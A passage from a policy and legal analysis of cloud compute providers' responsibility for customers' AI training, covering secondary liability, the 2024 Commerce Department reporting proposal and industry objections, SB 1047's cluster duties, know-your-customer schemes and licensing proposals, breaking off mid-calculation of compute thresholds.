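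Under *Cox*, the Times's original theory would probably have failed anyway. The test is whether Microsoft tailored the supercomputer to infringement. Microsoft did tailor it to OpenAI, but a supercomputer can also train a model on licensed articles or books whose copyright has expired. The Times's best reply might be that the Court was discussing a service for the general public, whereas Microsoft built this machine for one customer and allegedly knew what it was for.

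If courts decide that OpenAI's copying of the articles for training was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission, Microsoft can't be secondarily liable for it.

### Three providers and one hospital

Suppose again that criminals use the start-up's model to break into a hospital's computers. The table applies the tests to three possible providers. Its last row instead covers a copyright owner's complaint about the start-up's training data.

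| Claim | Only rents out chips | Warned that the model is dangerous | Invests and helps to design the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Unlikely | Uncertain | Plausible |
| Component liability | Unlikely | Unlikely | Plausible |
| Aiding and abetting | Unlikely | Uncertain, and depends on the warning | Plausible if it knew of a legal wrong |
| Contributory copyright infringement | Not liable under *Cox* | Not liable for knowledge alone under *Cox* | Liable only if it encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it |

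Only the copyright row is based on a Supreme Court decision that answers the question fairly directly. The other rows are inferences from cases about banks, social media and a chatbot.

A provider that only rents out chips is in the safest position. Its machines worked properly, so the hospital would struggle to find a defective component, and a court might treat the rental as a service rather than a product. The provider didn't know of any wrongdoing, which defeats a claim for aiding and abetting. To prove negligence, the hospital would have to persuade a court that a provider owes a duty to everyone a customer's model might harm, and that the provider caused an attack that criminals chose to carry out. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, although that restriction wouldn't apply to an injured patient.

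Suppose a security researcher sends the provider a letter with test results showing that the half-trained model can break into hospital networks, and the provider does nothing. After *Cox*, even many such letters wouldn't matter in a copyright case without evidence of intent. In an aiding-and-abetting case, the letter's content would matter a great deal. Training a model with a dangerous capability isn't in itself a legal wrong, so the provider could know about the danger without knowing of any violation. If the letter showed that the start-up was attacking hospitals from the rented machines, the provider would know of a wrong. The hospital would still have to show that providing ordinary computing was substantial assistance, which is difficult after *Taamneh*.

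The warning would probably help the hospital most in a negligence case, because it makes the harm foreseeable and the provider's contract lets the provider suspend the start-up. US law recognises negligent entrustment, which can make a person liable for lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. A provider has more control than the car's owner, because it can switch the machines off at any time. But a court might decide that a right to suspend a customer doesn't create a duty to do so, and suspension would come too late if the start-up had already published the weights.

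Requiring actual knowledge gives providers a reason not to investigate their customers. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited one case in which a bank's disregard of red flags didn't amount to knowledge of a customer's fraud, and another in which the allegations of knowledge were sufficient, partly because the bank's own investigator had looked into the accounts and noticed unusual activity. A provider that investigates a suspicious training run and then does nothing may therefore be worse off than one that never looked. Export law avoids this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Patent law does something similar, but Ochoa notes that recklessness isn't enough, because the defendant must have believed that the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

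The provider that invests in the start-up and helps to design its model is the most exposed, mainly because of the design work. Shareholders aren't normally liable for a company's wrongs, and a Florida court will make an exception only if the shareholder dominated the company and used it for an improper purpose. But if the provider's engineers chose the training data or decided to leave out a safeguard, the hospital could claim that the provider itself was negligent. If they contributed part of the model, the hospital could also bring a component claim like Garcia's. Their work would also make it harder for the provider to deny knowing what the model could do.

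Even this provider would have a defence that Google lacked. Garcia said the chatbot was defective because it seemed too human, whereas a model that finds software flaws for criminals is doing what the start-up built it to do. The hospital would have to argue that releasing such a model without adequate safeguards was itself a defect. Because the parties settled *Garcia*, no appeals court will use that case to set the limits of such an argument.

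## How providers argued against reporting their customers' training

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have applied before anyone was hurt, whereas a court considers what a provider knew only afterward. Trade associations, civil-liberties groups and researchers sent written comments, and industry commenters explained in some detail why cloud companies think someone else should be responsible for this reporting.

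### What Commerce proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was meant to carry out two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators catch up. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added the concern that such hackers would rent large clusters to train models. When the bureau announced the proposal, its head, Alan Estevez, said it put "foreign malicious cyber actors on notice".

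The first half of the proposal was a know-your-customer (KYC) rule. IaaS providers would have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and of anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. They would also have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. A provider could have avoided these checks if Commerce approved its programme for preventing abuse.

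The second half was about training. The AI order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large, general model that could pose serious security risks. A covered model had to meet the technical conditions for that term or have other "technical parameters of concern". It also needed capabilities that "could be used to aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity". Commerce's examples included finding software flaws, tricking people into giving up access, and spreading disinformation. Commerce planned to publish the exact technical conditions later, possibly including a computing threshold.

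The start-up training a model to find software flaws is American, so its provider would have had nothing to report. If the start-up were Canadian, its model would match one of Commerce's examples, but Commerce hadn't yet written the conditions that would determine whether such a small training run counted.

A provider had to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that "results or could result" in such training. Commerce took the definition of knowledge from export law, so a provider that deliberately avoided the facts would count as knowing them. It gave four examples:

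- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a provider's machines, and the model's specifications meet the conditions.
- An American company invests in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train a covered model.
- An American company trains a model for a foreign customer and realises partway through that the model will meet the conditions.
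- An American company trains a covered model for a foreign customer in a building that someone else owns. The company has to report this, but the landlord doesn't.

In each example, the reporting company learns about the model from a contract, an investment or its own work, so no provider has to discover a secret training run.

The provider had 15 days to file its report. The table compares the report's contents with the information an ordinary IaaS provider could be expected to have.

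| Item in the report | Would the provider have it? |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and contact details | Usually, though the customer may have lied |
| Means of payment, and the network addresses and times of access | Mostly |
| Start and finish dates of the run | Roughly, from the reservation |
| Main type of AI chip | Yes |
| Estimated number of operations | An upper limit, from billing records |
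| Other training practices | Only if the customer explained them |
| How the customer protects the weights | Only if the customer explained it |
| Thefts of weights and similar incidents in the past four years | Only if the customer disclosed them |

The maximum civil penalty was the higher of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. If the customer that rented 25,000 chips for 116 days paid a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, its bill would be about $139 million, and a provider that failed to report the transaction could owe up to $278 million. A wilful violation was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

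These penalties were severe, but the duty was fairly light. The provider didn't have to test the model, judge its safety or stop the run, although Commerce could ask follow-up questions.

### What providers said they couldn't see

The Consumer Technology Association (2024), a trade association with more than 1,300 members, wrote that providers generally can't see a model's "capabilities, training practices, and safeguards". Eleven associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said in a joint letter (CCIA, 2024) that the rule was impractical because providers "do not readily have access" to information about customers' training or cybersecurity.

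The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts and data centres as well as cloud companies, went further, saying that providers can't monitor what runs on their servers and have "no way of knowing" when a customer is training any AI model. It added that even if providers could look, they probably wouldn't employ anyone able to judge the model.

Other associations conceded that providers can see more. The Software & Information Industry Association wrote in SIIA (2024) that providers can normally see how much computing a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure, and the Consumer Technology Association agreed. The US Chamber of Commerce's comments, Voci (2024), added that providers can see the period of use. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's stronger claim may be true of many of its members, because most are small or medium-sized firms. The claim is hard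 to accept for a large provider, since network records and chip readings can reveal a good deal about what a cluster is doing.

The visibility argument therefore works as an objection to the last three rows of the table but not the first five. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members included Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, said that many providers "ensure they have limited access" to customers' data and that their contracts often forbid them to look. Providers' limited visibility is thus partly something they created and sold to customers. They had good reasons, but a limit they chose is a weaker excuse than one they can't change.

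The proposal also limited reporting to what providers knew or had good reason to believe. But it covered transactions that "could result" in the training of a large model. SIIA argued that almost any purchase of computing could at some point lead to such training, so a cautious provider would have to question nearly every customer. It asked Commerce to cover only transactions that actually result in such training. The request was reasonable, but a rule that excluded likely future training would often produce reports after the run had started.

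A provider could fill in the last three rows by asking its customers. SIIA thought customers were very unlikely to answer, and said that requiring providers to collect such information would be "at odds with the IaaS business model". That is probably true if only one provider asks. If every provider had to ask, a customer that refused to answer would have trouble finding chips elsewhere. SIIA's objection therefore depends on customers being able to use providers abroad, which is a separate argument.

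### Who should file the report

BSA proposed that foreign customers report directly to the US government when they use a very large amount of computing. The provider would only check that the customer had reported. In the longer term, BSA wanted developers to report to their own governments, which would share the information with one another.

This gives each party the task it is best placed to do, because the customer knows what it is training and how it protects the weights, and the provider knows how many chips it has rented out. BSA's check also helps with enforcement. The US government can't easily punish a foreign company for failing to file a form, but an American provider could refuse to supply the chips until the form arrived.

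The scheme's weak point is that a developer could hide a model by filing a false notice about a harmless one, since the provider would check only that a notice existed. A better version would also have the provider compare the notice with its own records. If a customer reported a run on 2,000 chips while renting 25,000, the provider could ask about the other 23,000 without reading any of the customer's data.

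The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to keep filing reports but to rely on customers to certify whether their models met Commerce's technical conditions. A "safe harbor" would protect providers from punishment for relying on these certifications.

Relying on a customer's certificate is sensible for a model's capabilities, because the provider has no better source. But the coalition's request didn't include an exception for certificates that the provider has reason to doubt. The coalition asked for such an exception elsewhere in the same filing, where it proposed letting providers trust individual foreign customers about their identity. It also cited a rule on television captions that protects distributors who rely on certificates, unless they knew or should have known that the certificates were false. With the same exception, certificates about AI models would work much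 like customers' statements under export law, which a supplier can trust until it notices a red flag.

One of the coalition's proposed safe harbours for identity checks was too generous. It would have let a provider treat any larger customer as American if the customer signed up from an American network address. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) warned that foreign attackers might use American front men or invent American identities supported by a US network address. IST thought the proposed checks would be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated governments.

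### The Stored Communications Act

The industry's best legal argument came from a privacy law of 1986. The Stored Communications Act forbids companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customers' records to the government, unless the government uses the right legal process or an exception applies. BSA set out three levels of protection:

- Basic subscriber information, such as a name, address or means of payment, requires a subpoena.
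- Other records about the customer require a court order.
- The content of communications requires a warrant.

The first part of the report that Commerce wanted from providers was nearly a list of what the Stored Communications Act calls basic subscriber information. BSA, a software trade group, thought the Act also protected the details of the training run, as either content or other records. The proposal would have required providers to send all of this to Commerce within 15 days, without a subpoena, court order or warrant.

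The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, reached the same conclusion in CDT (2024). Commerce relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions in a national emergency. CDT argued that such general powers can't override a specific privacy law. It cited an article by Robert Litt, a former top lawyer for US intelligence, and Richard Salgado, who had worked on computer crime at the Justice Department and later run law enforcement matters at Google.

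The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) also described a direct conflict with the Act. The initiative's members include technology companies and human-rights groups, so it isn't entirely independent of the industry. Commerce had written in general terms that the information it wanted was either unprotected or exempt, but the initiative noted that Commerce hadn't explained how the reports could comply with the Act.

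The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the government could already get subscriber information with a subpoena in a criminal investigation, or with a national security letter in a terrorism or spying case. But these tools help only when investigators already suspect someone. The Commerce Department wanted reports so that it could learn about training runs it had never heard of.

Commerce could perhaps have required providers to get customers' consent in their contracts, since the Act allows disclosure with consent. CDT said the consent exception didn't apply to the proposal as written. A court might also doubt that customers freely consent to a term that the government requires every American provider to include. A supercomputer that a provider builds for a single partner may not count as a service "to the public."

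The proposal required providers to record the network addresses from which foreign customers used their accounts. SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association said this continuous logging raised a second legal problem because it could amount to using a "pen register", a device that records whom someone contacts. Using a pen register normally requires a court order.

The Stored Communications Act argument is strong, but it applies only to disclosure to the government. The Act doesn't stop a provider from asking what a customer is training, refusing to serve one that won't answer, or keeping records. CDT accepted that the proposed record-keeping was legal under the Act but objected on privacy grounds, because two years of foreign customers' personal data would tempt thieves. The Act also doesn't prevent customers from reporting their own training runs, which is why BSA recommended that approach.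 Congress could change the law, but legislation can't enable a provider to infer a model's capabilities from its electricity use.

### How large is a large model?

CDT and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that Commerce's definition covered too much. CDT said that most large models can already help write attack software, that almost any text generator could produce disinformation, and that it was unclear which large models would fall outside the rule. The Coalition gave the example of a model that generates telephone numbers for a scammer to dial. Because Commerce defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, even a short fine-tuning job might count.

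Commerce planned to solve this with technical conditions that it would publish later as "interpretive rules". US law generally requires an agency to invite public comment before it creates new legal duties, but not before it interprets existing ones. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the conditions would create duties because they would determine which training runs providers had to report. That seems right, since a provider couldn't have worked out a specific number of FLOPs from the words "large AI model".

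Industry groups suggested a clear threshold instead. BSA accepted that KYC requirements "can play an important role" if they aim at the most capable models, and proposed 10^26 FLOPs, the figure in the AI order. The Chamber would have accepted reports from providers about foreign customers in countries of concern, provided that three conditions were met:

- The customer uses a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 FLOPs.
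- It uses advanced chips that are subject to US export controls.
- It does so within a limited period, such as three months.

The provider would then report only the amount of computing and the type of infrastructure. The Chamber wanted the time limit because a customer doing ordinary work for years might eventually reach any total. But the limit would also let slow training runs through. At 40% utilisation, the customer with 25,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOPs in 116 days. In 90 days, it would perform only:

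**25,000 × 7.8 million seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 = 7.8 × 10^25 FLOPs**

It would therefore escape the rule by training for an extra month. Commerce could have avoided this by counting the operations the chips could perform at full speed, which is about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOPs in 90 days. Providers can calculate that figure from their billing records.

BSA admitted that a computing threshold would catch some harmless uses of large clusters and miss powerful smaller models. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also thought a threshold was imperfect but probably the best option. They warned that developers were finding ways to train with less computing and might split a training run between providers so that none of them saw enough to report (Feldgoise and Dohmen 2024).

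The threshold would have changed the purpose of the rule. Commerce wanted to hear about models that could help attackers, but the Chamber proposed reporting customers that used a lot of computing, because providers can measure that. The reports would have omitted the Canadian version of the start-up, which used 2.6 × 10^24 FLOPs for a model that can hack into a bank, while including a much larger model for translating novels. This may still work well for the government, since the largest runs are more likely to produce the most capable models, but someone else would have to detect the smaller dangerous ones.

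### Cost, false names and customers who leave

Commerce estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that the most suitable census category contained more than 17,000. It also disputed Commerce's estimate that checking a customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39, citing a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on a single KYC review.

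SIIA made a similar comparison with American banks, which it said had spent $25 billion on KYC compliance in 2019, about 5.2% of their revenue. It applied the same share to $48.6 billion of American IaaS revenue and estimated a cost of about $2.5 billion a year.

That figure is a rough guess at best. Banks have to follow money-laundering rules that cloud companies don't, and a cloud company's customers may be easier or harder to check. The Chamber told Commerce not to compare KYC in banking with KYC for IaaS, because banks have international standards that cloud companies lack. SIIA made the same distinction when it argued that hackers would find ways around the rule, but it still used the banks' costs.

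The $2.5 billion estimate is for identity checks on ordinary customers. A duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOPs would have applied to very few customers, each spending heavily. Even a $4,500 review would add only about 0.003% to a $139 million bill.

Opponents also said that criminals would lie about who they were. Several associations quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. The associations preferred the proposal's alternative, which would exempt providers with good anti-abuse programmes from the checks. IST also had little confidence in identity checks and saw promise in this alternative, especially if providers worked together.

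This argument is good for a hacker who needs one server for an afternoon, but weaker for a customer that wants 25,000 chips for four months. An order that large normally involves negotiations and a large payment, so the provider can afford to investigate. Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks as an important first step, while accepting that the checks wouldn't stop every attacker.

Providers argued hardest that customers would leave. AWS said in its filing that the rule could drive customers to foreign providers and "less secure on-premises infrastructure" (quoted in Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). SIIA feared the same, and added that a foreign provider might be less willing to help American investigators. The Consumer Technology Association warned that other governments might copy the rule and demand information about American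 companies' models.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, who didn't represent the industry, took seriously the concern that requiring AI reports only in the United States would give both honest and dangerous developers a reason to choose a foreign provider. They recommended that Commerce go ahead with identity checks but not require the reports until allies had agreed to similar rules. The rule wouldn't even have applied to American providers' foreign subsidiaries.

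They also questioned why Commerce wanted to monitor training instead of use. Criminals had recently used Llama 2, which Meta had published, without needing to train a model themselves. A model's dangerous capabilities may also be unclear until people have tested or used it. This objection is serious for a rule against hackers, but it matters less if the aim is to learn early about very capable models. In that case, Feldgoise and Dohmen said, Commerce should have stated the aim openly.

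The threat that customers will leave is more believable for small customers than for large ones. A customer who needs a few servers can rent them in dozens of countries, but few companies anywhere can supply 25,000 advanced chips. Most of those chips are also subject to US export controls, which gives the US government some influence over providers abroad.

### The doctrine without its name

The comments from BSA and the Chamber, the joint letter, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's writing about AI models all use the reasoning of shared responsibility, though not the term. Under that reasoning, the provider runs the machines and the customer controls what happens on them, so questions about the model should go to the customer.

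The Internet Infrastructure Coalition came closest to the phrase "shared responsibility" when discussing resellers, which often keep their customers' details from the owner of the machines. It asked for "more finely tuned divisions of responsibility" between companies in the chain. Commerce had partly done this by requiring foreign resellers to report to their American supplier and treating American resellers as providers in their own right. But Commerce still gave much the same duties to companies with very different information.

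The trade groups may have avoided naming the shared-responsibility model because it wouldn't have helped them. The model divides the work of protecting a customer's systems, but Commerce was worried about people whom the customer might attack. The name also suggests that the provider bears some responsibility. The groups did say in the joint letter that their members "take seriously their responsibility" to stop criminals from using their services. Commerce also used the word in the heading of its draft regulations, which referred to providers' "Responsibility To Verify the Identity of Their Customers".

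Of all the comments, BSA's came closest to a responsibility matrix for dangerous models. It suggested that customers report and providers check, which would give providers a small but real task. SIIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition mostly used the shared-responsibility model to explain what providers shouldn't have to do. Microsoft, a BSA member, had supported know-your-customer (KYC) duties for cloud providers in its 2023 policy proposals, so some of the industry's resistance was to this rule's details rather than to the whole idea.

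### What became of the proposal

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports. This didn't affect the identity checks in the same way, because they came from Trump's own 2021 order. In a policy database's copy of the Department of Commerce's text from March 2025, the reports and the checks were both still part of a proposed rule, which was not binding. By late 2026, other approaches had largely replaced the idea of compulsory training reports.

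The proposed Cloud Security Act would let providers report customers voluntarily. A provider that wanted to do so might need such a law, because the Stored Communications Act restricts voluntary disclosures as well as compulsory ones.

The November 2026 export-control rule on remote access resembles what the Chamber had asked for in 2024, because it targets particular countries and relies on facts a provider can check, such as the number of advanced chips. It also weakens the argument that customers would leave, since it applies to American-controlled chips in foreign data centres. But a licence requirement can stop a training run altogether, a much heavier burden than a report due within 15 days.

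Providers continued to use the visibility argument outside this dispute. In May 2025, for example, Microsoft used it when answering questions about the Israeli military's use of its software.

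## Proposals to give providers a larger share

Researchers, California's legislature and two of the largest cloud companies have suggested duties that cloud providers could take on, whereas industry comments on the 2024 federal proposal were mostly about duties they shouldn't have. The suggestions range from safer default settings to refusing computing power to anyone a government hasn't approved. They also differ in what triggers a duty and who checks that the provider performs it.

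### Google's "shared fate"

Google Cloud offers "shared fate" as an alternative to shared responsibility. Google objects that the older model gives customers a list of duties without helping them succeed. Customers have to understand every service they rent and every setting, and misconfiguration causes most cloud breaches. Under shared fate, Google supplies ready-made configurations called blueprints, many with its recommended security settings already switched on.

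The arrangement also includes insurance. A customer can generate data about the security of its Google Cloud account and send it to Munich Re or Allianz for a quote. The insurers would bear the losses they agree to cover. Google's description does not commit it to paying for any losses itself, so it shares the customer's fate only in a loose sense.

Customers choose whether to use these services, so no event triggers them, and no regulator checks that Google provides them. They are still worth having, because AWS and Snowflake improved their defaults only after customers had lost data, and safe settings from the start could prevent some of those losses. But the services are still meant for the customer's own security. A blueprint could help the start-up protect its weights from theft, but it wouldn't affect what the start-up trained.

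### Identity checks without training reports

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, recommended that Congress order the Bureau of Industry and Security to finish its 2024 rule but drop the requirement to report on AI training. Providers would verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing the customer rents, and the bureau would enforce the rule. An act of Congress would also strengthen the bureau's legal authority, which some commenters had questioned.

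This version would avoid most of the objections to the training reports. But it would give the provider no responsibility for dealing with an American customer, or with a foreign one that gives its real name and then trains a dangerous model.

### SB 1047's duties for computing clusters

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered American customers too. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", a set of machines with a very fast network that could train AI and perform at least 10^20 operations per second.

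The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". The main kind of covered model took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check this information again before each later use on that scale
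- log the network addresses and times of access
- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or run models

The operator would have kept its records for seven years and given them to California's attorney general on request.

These duties had few consequences for the customer. If the operator concluded that a customer did intend to train a covered model, it didn't have to refuse the order or tell anyone. The section also didn't specify when the operator should shut machines down. In effect, the operator had to keep accurate records and be able to shut machines down, which would still have helped an investigator who heard about a secret training run or an operator that learned of an attack in progress.

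The penalties specific to operators were small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. If a customer was paying $139 million for computing, the first penalty would have been less than 0.04% of that. A violation that caused or threatened serious harm carried a penalty of up to 10% of the market price of the computing used for training, or $13.9 million in this example. The wording didn't clearly exclude operators from this larger penalty.

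The bill would have voided contract terms that waived liability under it. It would also have banned terms that shifted this liability to people in exchange for using a developer's products. The second ban mentioned only developers, so a cloud company might still have used its standard indemnity to pass a penalty on to its customer.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions computing providers only when describing the bill. He objected mainly that rules for the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

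By contrast, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had defended the same thresholds for their narrow scope. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), he stressed that the bill covered only companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which would exempt most smaller start-ups.

Both had a point. A size threshold exempts small developers, including the few whose models are dangerous. But California could have set different thresholds for different requirements. A developer of a covered model would have had to write a detailed safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year, which a company of 20 people could hardly afford. The cluster section would have required little more of a customer than filling in a form, so its threshold could have been much lower.

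### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already proposed a stricter set of checks for the whole United States. The checks would apply to customers whose total purchase of computing operations reached a threshold. They suggested initially setting it at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached, and reviewing it regularly. Customers training at that level could manage some extra paperwork, since GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train.

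A provider would complete its checks before a customer crossed the threshold. It would identify the customer's directors and owners, verify them against government registers, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. If the customer was another provider renting the machines out again, the original provider might have to investigate who was using them.

The provider would also keep monitoring customers after approving them. If a customer said it was serving a finished model but its usage suggested training, the provider would reassess the customer. The provider would report customers that matched a government risk profile, such as those with unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern, and refuse customers that the law excluded. The Commerce Department would run and enforce the scheme.

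Unlike SB 1047's cluster section, this scheme could make access to computing depend on safety practices. If the government required certain practices, the provider would ask a customer to confirm compliance before renting it the chips. The provider wouldn't have to test the customer's model.

Egan and Heim took much of the design from banking, where the record is mixed. US regulators didn't enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act for its first decade or so, and few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. SB 1047's small penalties might therefore have been enough to get providers' attention if they had been enforced.

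Bank customers also learned to split large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could similarly split a training run between providers.

Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to catch this, but noted that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so they asked the government for guidance. Alternatively, each provider could report its figure to the Commerce Department, which could add the figures up without telling either company about the other's customers.

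### The four roles

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for providers in dealing with customers who use enough computing to develop or run the most advanced models. They offered these roles as a model for debate.

- **Securer.** The provider protects models from theft. Heim and colleagues thought existing measures were probably good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against persistent experts with plenty of money. They suggested that the law could set a higher standard, as it does for health and defence data.
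- **Record keeper.** The provider keeps records of who used its machines and how much. After an incident, investigators could use them to trace a harmful system to its developer.
- **Verifier.** The provider checks what customers tell it, for example that they trained several small models and not one large one. Less risky customers might face only occasional spot checks.
- **Enforcer.** The provider withholds, slows or cuts off computing when a customer breaks the rules.

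The securer's role is the provider's role in the original shared-responsibility model, held to a higher standard, and providers already keep many of the required records for billing. Verification and enforcement would be a larger change, because the provider would help a regulator supervise the customer. Heim and colleagues compared this to the duties of airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes have to refuse boarding.

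In one version, a provider would withhold the chips until the customer proved it had told the government about its planned training run. This duty is attractive because a receipt is easy to check, and the provider could check it without knowing anything about the model. The government would decide what to do with the information.

Heim and colleagues wanted to keep verification and enforcement separate. The police might have good reason to ask a provider to cut off a customer that had passed every check. And when a provider finds a discrepancy, a question from the regulator may be a better response than stopping a training run that costs $139 million.

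### What the US Constitution allows

Verification raises constitutional questions if the government requires it. Lu (2025) considered two of them in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally apply to companies, but a company can become the government's agent if the law makes it carry out a search. Lu thought the 2024 federal proposal avoided this problem because it required providers to report only what they knew. A law that made them look through customers' training data would be much more vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge.

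Usage records have less protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally can't claim a constitutional right to privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court applied this to the telephone numbers a person had dialled. Lu expected courts to treat chip counts and usage logs the same way, but to protect encrypted data. Courts haven't yet settled the question for cloud storage, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create a constitutional right to privacy.

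The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the burden isn't excessive. It could therefore probably require a provider to report that a customer used 25,000 chips for 116 days. It is more doubtful that the government could require the provider to say whether the customer's model could help attackers, because the provider would have to give an opinion.

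Lu also argued that the government couldn't force providers to write software that defeats their own encryption. This part of the argument is less certain because it depends on treating the software as a form of expression, and courts distinguish between code that expresses ideas and code that only performs a function. A court might have settled the question in 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way.

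These legal limits are close to the technical ones. Lu accepted that they have a drawback, because the easiest information to collect isn't the most closely related to danger.

The limits apply to government orders, not to a provider's own business decisions. Heim and colleagues pointed out that a provider could add safety conditions to its terms of service. AWS could ask its largest customers for the results of their capability tests without violating the Constitution.

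### Licensed data centres

Microsoft proposed stronger controls in its May 2023 paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. A new regulator would license the developers of highly capable models and the data centres those models depend on. To get a licence, a data-centre operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture". An operator without one couldn't host such models, a more serious consequence than SB 1047's fines.

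A licensed operator would protect models from attack and exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator. In sensitive cases, it would also have to know who was using a model. Microsoft suggested that operators might report any use of computing that looked like a large training run. For an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, the operator would need its own way to intervene if the application's controls failed.

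Microsoft's proposal was inconsistent about which data centres would need a licence. The text referred to those used for "testing or deployment", while the chart also included training. Under the text's wording, a company that hosted only training runs might not have needed a licence.

Microsoft also called the amount of computing an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and wanted to replace this trigger soon with a threshold based on capabilities. Such a threshold would match the danger better and could determine whether a developer may release a model. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so a rule about starting a training run still has to use something known in advance, such as the number of chips.

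Licensing would make cloud companies gatekeepers for their competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about two-thirds of the cloud market, and Ramzanali observed that they are suppliers, customers, competitors and investors of the companies that rent from them. Google already knows how many chips a rival developer rents from it. If it had to verify the rival's compliance, it might also learn what the rival was training and how the tests had gone, and it could use enforcement duties to delay the rival's model by finding a problem with the rival's paperwork.

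Heim and colleagues expected the effect on competition to be limited, because the rules would cover only the largest providers and customers running workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But those customers are the ones most likely to compete with the provider's own models, so a narrow rule would reduce the number of conflicts of interest without making the remaining ones less serious.

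Ramzanali recommended structural separation, a rule that bars a company from owning businesses in two connected markets. Separating cloud companies from AI developers would remove the conflict, but it would be an enormous change to make for a reporting rule. It would be simpler to send the sensitive answers to the regulator and give the provider only a receipt. The regulator could also decide whether to stop a training run, except in an emergency.

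Licences could also favour large cloud companies, which can afford to meet the standards. Microsoft said that a licence holder needn't be a large cloud company and that developers could qualify with their own data centres. A small provider might still find the standards too expensive, depending on how the regulator wrote them.

### A pause button, and ways round it

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the most demanding role for providers. They would log all access and use under each customer's verified identity, report suspicious activity, and refuse computing power above a set threshold to anyone who hadn't passed the checks. Governments or an international body would supervise them, and chips might report large workloads automatically. If governments agreed to pause the training of more powerful models, providers would enforce the pause by withholding computing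 power.

A developer that disliked such rules could look for a provider in another country. Heim and colleagues thought their scheme would succeed only if several countries adopted it, and this scheme is global from the start. Egan and Heim were more hopeful about the United States acting first, because it has many of the providers and a lot of influence over the supply of chips. The November 2026 export rule is some evidence for their view.

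Rules for cloud companies could also lead developers to buy their own chips, which would weaken oversight. A provider can stop renting out a machine at any moment, but, as Egan and Heim pointed out, nobody can take back an exported chip. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers partly because it would encourage China to rely on its own technology or find computing power elsewhere.

Some large developers own their data centres, so they have no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as both provider and customer, so that it couldn't avoid the rules by calling its training "internal". That would close the legal gap, but the company would be verifying its own statements, so a regulator would have to inspect its records or send someone else to do it.

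### One large run and one small one

Two American customers show what these proposals would catch. The first is the customer that rents 25,000 chips for 116 days for about $139 million. At 42% utilisation, its run uses 1.05 × 10^26 FLOPs. The second customer is the start-up, which this time downloads another company's published model and fine-tunes it on attack programs. It needs only 100 chips for ten days. Even at full speed, they could perform no more than:

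**100 × 864,000 × 10^15 = 8.6 × 10^22 FLOPs**

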